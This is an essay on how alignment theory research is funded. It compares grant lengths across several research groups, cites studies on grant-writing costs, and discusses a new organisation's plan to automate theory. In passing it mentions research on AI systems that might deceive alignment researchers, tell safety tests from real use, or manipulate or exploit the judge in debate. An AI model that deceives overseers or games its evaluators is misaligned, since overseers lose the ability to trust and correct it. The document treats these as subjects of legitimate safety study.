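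Alignment theorists often have to choose definitions as well as prove things about them. Suppose a theorist defines an honest assistant as one that never makes a statement it considers more likely false than true. An AI system could prove within minutes that some assistant meets the definition, and a program could confirm every step. But an assistant that says nothing also meets it, as does one that mentions every true fact about a used car except the failing brakes. A proof checker would not detect that the definition is wrong, because it only checks whether the conclusion follows.

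In their launch post, the founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and say that current models have less of the necessary judgement than the best human researchers. People learn this judgement through long experience and close mentoring. The founders hope to bring together experts who have it, let them direct many AI systems at once, and collect data from their decisions so that later models can learn to make similar ones. The post cites Bowkis and colleagues' *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which discusses the danger that some mistakes in such work will be very hard to catch. The founders are not confident that automation will succeed in time, even if the AI systems are not deliberately deceiving them.

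Fast proofs help people choose definitions, which is a better reply than waiting for models with good taste. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new non-profit led by cryptographers and other researchers, draws on their experience in arguing that "definitions and constructions develop together", because a new protocol may reveal the right concept and an impossibility proof may show that the problem needs restating. An AI system asked to find the most useless assistant that still counts as honest would quickly produce one that says nothing. The theorist could then revise the definition the same afternoon, and try several versions in the time that one used to take.

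How much AI shortens a project depends on which parts of the work take the most time. Suppose a project takes one year of proving and checking and two years of finding the right concepts. If AI only makes the proving and checking ten times faster, the project still takes about two years and a month. If quick feedback also halves the search for concepts, it takes a little over a year. An AI system might now do much of Santiago Cifuentes's extension of the world-model theorem in days, but it would have helped Dovetail's first fellows less, because they had no theorem to start from.

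Resolution will begin with modest automation. Its founders expect the early work to look like ordinary AI-assisted programming, with people and models gradually building something large together. The system behind the Erdős result ran without supervision on a long list of well-defined problems, and alignment has no such list yet.

### Doubts about the plan

Outside criticism has been mild. The few replies to the launch post are friendly, though one reader asked Resolution to include research on what a powerful AI system should aim for, because the answer affects everything else.

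In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he left the institute, Irving said of the new organisation's projects that "we don't have any single bet that is all that likely to work". The launch post lists five broad areas: scalable oversight, learning theory, heuristic arguments (attempts to estimate from a model's internal workings what it will do), game theory and personas (stable patterns in how a model behaves). If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, at least one would succeed about 41% of the time. The founders hope for better odds because partial success in one area may fill a gap in another. However, all five depend on automation working soon, so they may all fail if it doesn't.

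Agent foundations, which the same foundation's 2025 call for research left out, appears on the list as part of game theory. Its inclusion is not a commitment. Resolution will begin with only some of the areas, depending on which research directors join, and its founders expect to apply ideas from agent foundations to existing language models. Directors will have considerable freedom over research and hiring but will report to Irving, so a programme could still end as MIRI's did.

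The founders chose not to join an AI company, partly because "we might need to yell" if they find that alignment is too hard. They also think that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them experimental. When Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, he thought that most of the safety work he would want to do fitted better inside a company, a view he now calls "a bad take". Clark also values Resolution's freedom to raise the alarm.

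That freedom has limits. Resolution has one funder, and it expects much of the next wave of donations to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. It also needs the companies' permission to use their best models. It could still publish a warning, but the people it might have to criticise could control both its future income and its access to models.

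Its effect on smaller groups is harder to predict. The base grant includes a small budget for funding research elsewhere, and the founders promise to speak up for small organisations with donors and, where possible, to share their software for automating research. They acknowledge that experienced researchers are scarce and that they may recruit people who would otherwise found or lead other groups. For now they don't plan to hire anyone who still needs substantial mentoring, which would exclude many graduates of Iliad and PIBBSS. In the launch post, they admit that this may reduce opportunities for younger researchers and ask for ideas about postdoc-like positions for those with their own research agendas.

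## Whether short grants can support research that takes years

In most of the seven cases, one payer supports a theorist for somewhere between a few weeks and two years.

| Case | Main payers | Typical sum | Length of support | Main output | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | Open Philanthropy, Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | about $30,000 per extra fellow | 3 months | papers in several fields, few on agent foundations | university posts, AI companies, new groups |
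| Dovetail | Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), then ARIA | $60,000 for the first cohort, later £36,000 a year per person | 3 months plus an extension, later 10 weeks with a year for some | eight posts, then a theorem | new recruits in 2026, no successor grant yet |
| Simplex | Astera | salary of $140,000 to $200,000 | a job with no published end date | a series of papers on belief geometry | a larger team, still with Astera |
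| Iliad | unnamed donors | $5,000 per course place, $18,000 per fellow | 4 weeks or about 3 months | course materials, nine workshop papers | more cohorts, no count of follow-on grants |
| Independent researchers | SFF, LTFF | tens of thousands of dollars (LTFF), $79,000 to $593,000 (SFF, 2025) | usually up to about a year, then a new application | natural latents, infra-Bayesianism | repeated grants for the best known |
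| Government funds | AISI's Alignment Project and its partners | £50,000 to £1 million | 4 to 24 months | 60 projects, most unfinished | no second round so far |
| Timaeus | SFF, then Coefficient Giving | $276,000, mostly a matching pledge, then $160 million | one annual round, then no published end date | work on the learning coefficient | merger into Resolution |

Only Simplex and Resolution offer theorists something like an ordinary job. Elsewhere, researchers who want to continue with a problem usually have to find their next funder while working for the current one.

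### How much research a grant buys

As a rough illustration, suppose a newcomer works full-time and needs six weeks of start-up time, which was Alex Altair's estimate for agent foundations. A 10-week fellowship then leaves four weeks for research, or 40% of the time. A one-year post leaves 46 weeks, or 88%. The post is about five times as long but leaves more than eleven times as much time for research.

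The researcher also has to look for the next grant, and several studies have measured how long that takes. Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, surveyed people who had applied to two British research councils. Lead applicants spent a median of 25 working days on a proposal, and about 23% of proposals succeeded, so a lead applicant spends about 109 working days, or 22 weeks, for each success. That estimate is probably far too high for alignment theory, because the applicants were asking for £849,000 on average. Only 9% of those contacted about preparing a proposal replied, and people annoyed by the process may have been more likely to reply, which could also have raised the estimate.

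American applicants reported spending less time on proposals. Von Hippel and von Hippel (2015), in *To Apply or Not to Apply*, asked 195 astronomers and psychologists about their latest proposal. Lead investigators had spent an average of 116 hours on it, nearly three full working weeks, and those who spent longer were no more likely to win funding.

An Australian scheme for health-services research is closer to the grants that theorists receive. It asked for short proposals and made awards of about AU$60,000 to AU$75,000. According to *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*, applicants took about seven days on average to apply. But only 21 of the 228 eligible applications over four rounds were funded, so applicants together spent about 77 working days for each award. A short form saves each applicant time, but the field can still lose a lot of time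 if many people apply for little money.

A theorist who applies to two small funds probably spends about three weeks on the proposals, at seven days each. The table shows the six weeks of start-up time plus either this light search or the heavy British one.

| Length of support | Research left after start-up | After a light search too (3 weeks) | After a heavy search too (22 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
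| 10 weeks | 4 weeks (40%) | 1 week (10%) | none |
| 26 weeks | 20 weeks (77%) | 17 weeks (65%) | none |
| 52 weeks | 46 weeks (88%) | 43 weeks (83%) | 24 weeks (46%) |
| 104 weeks | 98 weeks (94%) | 95 weeks (91%) | 76 weeks (73%) |

The timing of grant applications may be a bigger problem for fellows than the hours they take. The Australian scheme took six to eight weeks to decide, which is quick. Even so, a fellow on a 10-week programme would have to apply between the second and fourth weeks, while still learning the field, to get an answer before the stipend stopped. SFF closed its 2026 main round on 22 April, so a fellow who started in June had already missed it.

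Renewal helps most when it keeps the same person on the same problem. Suppose a funder can pay for 40 weeks, each search for money takes three of those weeks, and each new person needs six to get started. A single 40-week grant then yields 31 weeks of research. Four consecutive 10-week grants yield 22 if they go to one person and four if they go to four newcomers. Fellowships mostly give short grants to newcomers, but they exist to find and train people, so weeks of research are not the fairest way to judge them.

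Applying again for the same idea doesn't save much time either. Australian medical researchers needed 38 days for a new proposal and 28 for a resubmitted one, according to *Can't We Do Better?*. In 2012 they spent about 550 working years on proposals to one national funder, and *A survey of early-career researchers in Australia* reports that 435 of those years went into failed proposals.

The calculation is crude. After his first cohort, Altair thought that getting people up to speed took three months, which would leave nothing of a 10-week fellowship and 39 weeks of a one-year post. Someone like Paul Riechers of Simplex, who has years of relevant mathematical experience, needs far less. Writing a proposal isn't entirely wasted time, since 80% of the British applicants thought it had improved their thinking. The table also gives every week equal weight, but four scattered weeks are probably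 worth less than a tenth of forty consecutive ones to someone working on a hard definition.

### What longer support did for other scientists

The best-known evidence that longer support changes research comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, appointed scientists for five years and let them choose their projects. It tolerated early failure and gave scientists it dropped about two years of declining support while they looked for other money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, mostly funded projects that scientists had described in advance, on shorter cycles, and was much less forgiving at renewal.

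Azoulay and his co-authors compared 73 HHMI investigators with winners of early-career prizes who had similar records before the appointments. The HHMI group then published about 39% more papers, and nearly twice as many among the most-cited 1%. They also published about a third more papers that attracted fewer citations than any of their earlier ones, and they were more likely to change direction. One would expect this pattern from people who take bigger risks.

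Besides longer funding, these scientists had more money, more freedom and the prestige of the appointment. The institute had also picked them, and statistical matching on past papers can't account for anything its committees saw that the papers didn't show. The study is evidence for giving long, failure-tolerant support to people who have already done good work. In alignment theory, that describes John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and the former MIRI team much better than it does a new fellow.

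Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tried to isolate the effect of a grant's length. They asked 4,175 professors at about 150 American research institutions to imagine a grant with a random amount between $100,000 and $2 million and a random length between 2 and 10 years. Each professor then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would allow, such as working faster or pursuing riskier projects.

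Overall, 36% of the professors chose speed, and doubling the length of the grant lowered that share by about four percentage points. Longer grants increased willingness to take risks only among professors with tenure. All the effects were small, and changing a grant's size or length by 15% to 30%, about as much as real funders vary them, moved the answers by only one or two percentage points.

In a second experiment, Myers and Tham offered each professor a short grant and asked how large a longer one would have to be to seem equally good. On average, professors would give up about $57,000 to gain a year, or 7% of the average grant on offer. The researchers summarise these answers by treating the value of A dollars over D years as proportional to

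A^0.77 × D^0.23.

By this formula, a professor would accept about $405,000 over six years instead of $500,000 over three, so professors seem to care far more about money than time.

These are answers to hypothetical questions from the 3% of professors who completed the survey, though Myers and Tham found that the respondents' funding and publications resembled those of other professors. A larger problem with applying the answers to alignment theory is that the professors' salaries already covered most of their time. Only about $25,000 of their average salary of $157,000 depended on grants, so a professor whose grant ends loses an assistant or some equipment but keeps the job. A theorist who lives on a grant can make $100,000 last twice as long only by living on half as much. The low price that professors put on an extra year is therefore weak evidence of what such a theorist would pay for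 one.

The result about tenure applies better here. If long grants encourage risk mainly among people whose jobs are safe, extending a theorist's grant from one year to two may not make a ten-year question attractive. The professors PIBBSS and the Alignment Project recruited already have job security, at no cost to AI safety funders.

### Short grants as a test

The best argument for short grants is that a funder who can't judge theorists from their applications can pay them for a few months and see what they do. Suppose 20 newcomers apply, four of them are suited to the work, and each is paid $4,000 a month, the PIBBSS stipend in London. Paying all 20 for a year costs $960,000. Paying all 20 for three months and then the best four for two more years costs $624,000, and those four get 27 months of funding instead of 12. Dovetail's 10-week work trials serve the same purpose.

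The plan depends on the trial revealing who is suited. In three months, with half the time spent learning the field, a mentor can see how quickly somebody picks up mathematics and whether they ask good questions, but it is much harder to see whether they could stay with a vague problem for three years. Formal review isn't obviously better. Von Hippel and von Hippel cite a large study in which agreement between grant reviewers was only 0.15 to 0.2, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

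The plan also depends on money for the second stage, where the seven cases look weakest. Iliad has not reported how many of its first residents found follow-on funding, and PIBBSS's fellows asked for more support after the programme ended. Early results can weigh too heavily in later funding decisions. Of the 50 American researchers who applied in 2009 to 2011 and again in 2012, 17 of the 35 who had won before won in 2012, compared with 1 of the 15 who had not. The sample is tiny, and the gap might mean that the winners were better or that reviewers trust people whom other reviewers have already trusted. If it's the latter, a newcomer who fails the first cheap test may not get another.

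Repeated renewal is also riskier for somebody without a salary. A theorist who lives on one grant at a time, with even odds on each application, has a one-in-eight chance of winning three in a row. With 80% odds the chance is about one in two. A professor with even odds would lose all three applications only one time in eight, and would still have a job. Wentworth has got through several renewals, but nobody has counted the people who stopped after one. Overlapping grants, which Open Philanthropy used to give MIRI, reduce the risk.

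### The pull towards quick experiments

In 1948 the physicist Leo Szilard wrote a satirical story, which Pollitt and colleagues retell, about how competing for grants pushes scientists towards safe problems. A rich man wants to slow science down, and the narrator advises him to set up a foundation that awards grants by committee, because scientists would then choose problems "pretty certain to lead to publishable results" and science would soon dry up.

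A short grant may strengthen the pull toward work that can be finished quickly. Altair said his first cohort produced no papers because three months is long enough for a small experiment but not for useful progress in agent foundations. PIBBSS listed five papers for donors, and none was strictly on agent foundations, which fits his explanation. The Alignment Project's milestone payments add to the pressure for quick results.

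Exceptions include Martín Soto's summer at PIBBSS and Santiago Cifuentes's first months at Dovetail. Both began with a question that somebody had already stated fairly precisely. Short grants seem to favour well-posed questions at least as much as experiments.

Longer grants might also change less than critics hope. Many fellows want jobs afterwards, and AI companies hire people who can run experiments, so a fellow might choose an experiment even on a two-year grant. The small effects that Myers and Tham found among professors also suggest this. They found that larger grants led professors to expand current projects and that smaller ones led them towards new directions, although the finding about smaller grants was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests. If it is real, small grants may be better for starting new work than for finishing it.

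### Mentors and colleagues

Some of the differences between the cases have little to do with length. Dovetail's first cohort and Cifuentes each had about three months, but Cifuentes could turn to two leaders and started from a recent theorem. PIBBSS's organisers thought its second summer went better than its first, although it wasn't any longer.

Independent researchers also give some support to this view, since Wentworth and Kosoy have each worked closely with a partner. A beginner might gain less from two years alone than from three months with someone who can see why a proof fails. If so, a funder with little money should pay for good mentors' time.

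Still, it is hard to keep good colleagues together without long-term support. Simplex has several researchers who can check each other's work because Astera has kept paying them. Few people would move to another city to join a group with six months of money left. Ryan Kidd, whose programme at MATS is built around mentors, thinks that some researchers need a year or two.

A funder could find out more at modest cost. When a group like Dovetail decides whom to keep for a year, there are probably a few fellows it would be about equally happy to keep. It could choose among them by lottery and, two years later, compare the work of those it kept with the work of those it didn't. Several groups would have to take part, because one group has too few fellows for a clear answer. Some of the British applicants whom Pollitt and colleagues surveyed also proposed lotteries among proposals good enough to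 fund, but because they worried about biased reviewers and thought such proposals differed little in quality.

### Shah's complaint about theory

Longer grants would be wasted if the theory itself were of little use. At a London workshop run by the research organisation FAR.AI in March 2026, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that many theoretical proposals have lost touch with how companies train and deploy modern systems, according to the organisers' summary, *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). He thought theory most useful when it addresses topics practitioners care about, makes predictions they can test, offers concrete solutions, and accounts for practical constraints such as computing costs.

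Some theory in the seven cases meets part of this standard. Simplex's researchers correctly predicted which small network would fail, though on a toy process of no interest to companies. Other work at the same workshop was closer to practice. Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University proposed using the game theory of players who forget, so that a model could not tell a safety test from real use. Rory Greig, also of Google DeepMind, showed that debate can make it harder for a model in training to manipulate the model that judges it. Konstantinos Voudouris of the AI Security Institute found that debate can backfire when the debaters exploit a judge's biases.

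Debate is a useful example because it began as theory. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, partly by analogy with results in complexity theory. Eight years later, people at AI companies are still working out when it helps. No grant in the table lasts that long. Irving and others kept working on debate in salaried jobs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute.

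Agent foundations researchers could reply that today's practitioners are the wrong judges. They want to understand problems that may appear only in far more capable systems, and nobody training models now has encountered those problems. This is a fair point, but it leaves them without one way to show progress. Neither Shah's tests nor this reply gives a way to tell theory that is early from theory that will never matter. Dovetail is betting that a few general properties of agents determine whether they are safe, and it could be wrong for years without any experiment showing it.

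Short-term funding may also cause some of the disconnection that Shah describes. People learn what training costs and which methods are hard to implement by working near model training, and a fellow with ten weeks in London has little chance to do that. Richens and colleagues proved their theorem about world models at Google DeepMind, Shah's employer, where such knowledge is easy to get. If so, his criticism is a stronger argument for longer posts near the people who train models than for doing less theory.

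His list is a suitable filter for projects that promise to soon change how companies train models, including much of what Resolution and the Alignment Project want to do. If funders applied it to everything, Dovetail and Kosoy's group, CORAL, would probably lose their funding. A funder who wants some work like theirs has to judge it on other grounds, such as whether other mathematicians find the definitions useful.

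### If there is little time left

The hardest objection to multi-year support is that powerful AI may arrive before the research is finished. MIRI's leaders closed their agent foundations team largely for this reason.

The objection that AI may arrive before a long project is finished is weaker than it looks for someone who is uncertain about the date. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that AI arrives and makes unfinished work useless, and a funder can pay for either one four-year project or four one-year projects in a row. If AI certainly won't arrive, the long project has to be worth as much as four short ones. With a 10% chance each year it has to be worth about 4.7 short ones, with 20% about 5.8, and with 30% about 7.4. Even at 30%, where the chance of finishing the long project is only 24%, the value it needs has less than doubled. A funder who thinks the right definition of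 an agent is worth a dozen small results should therefore still pay for it, while one who thinks it is worth three should not pay for it even if AI certainly won't arrive.

The calculation assumes that a long project produces nothing until it ends, which makes long projects look worse than they are. Wentworth and Kosoy published useful pieces along the way. But it also assumes that a four-year project finishes on time, and research of this kind often takes longer. MIRI gave up on agent foundations after more than a decade. Somebody who thinks the remaining problems need twenty years and that advanced AI is five years away should expect little from grants of any length, unless AI systems speed up the theoretical work as Resolution hopes.

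Funders can also promise long support without tying researchers to long projects. A four-year salary lets a theorist drop a line of work in the second year if AI progress makes it pointless, and the HHMI scientists, who had similar freedom, did change direction more often. But the funder gives up the chance to move the money. ARIA used that chance in late 2025 when it dropped part of its Safeguarded AI programme.

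A short timeline also counts against short grants. If only three years remain, the field can't spare six of every ten paid weeks for teaching newcomers, many of whom will need a year or more before they can contribute. Iliad's leaders want to bring in people quickly because they think time is short. If they are right, the same money would probably be better spent paying theorists who already know the problems for the whole three years, such as Abram Demski and his former colleagues at MIRI, who had to look for money in 2024.
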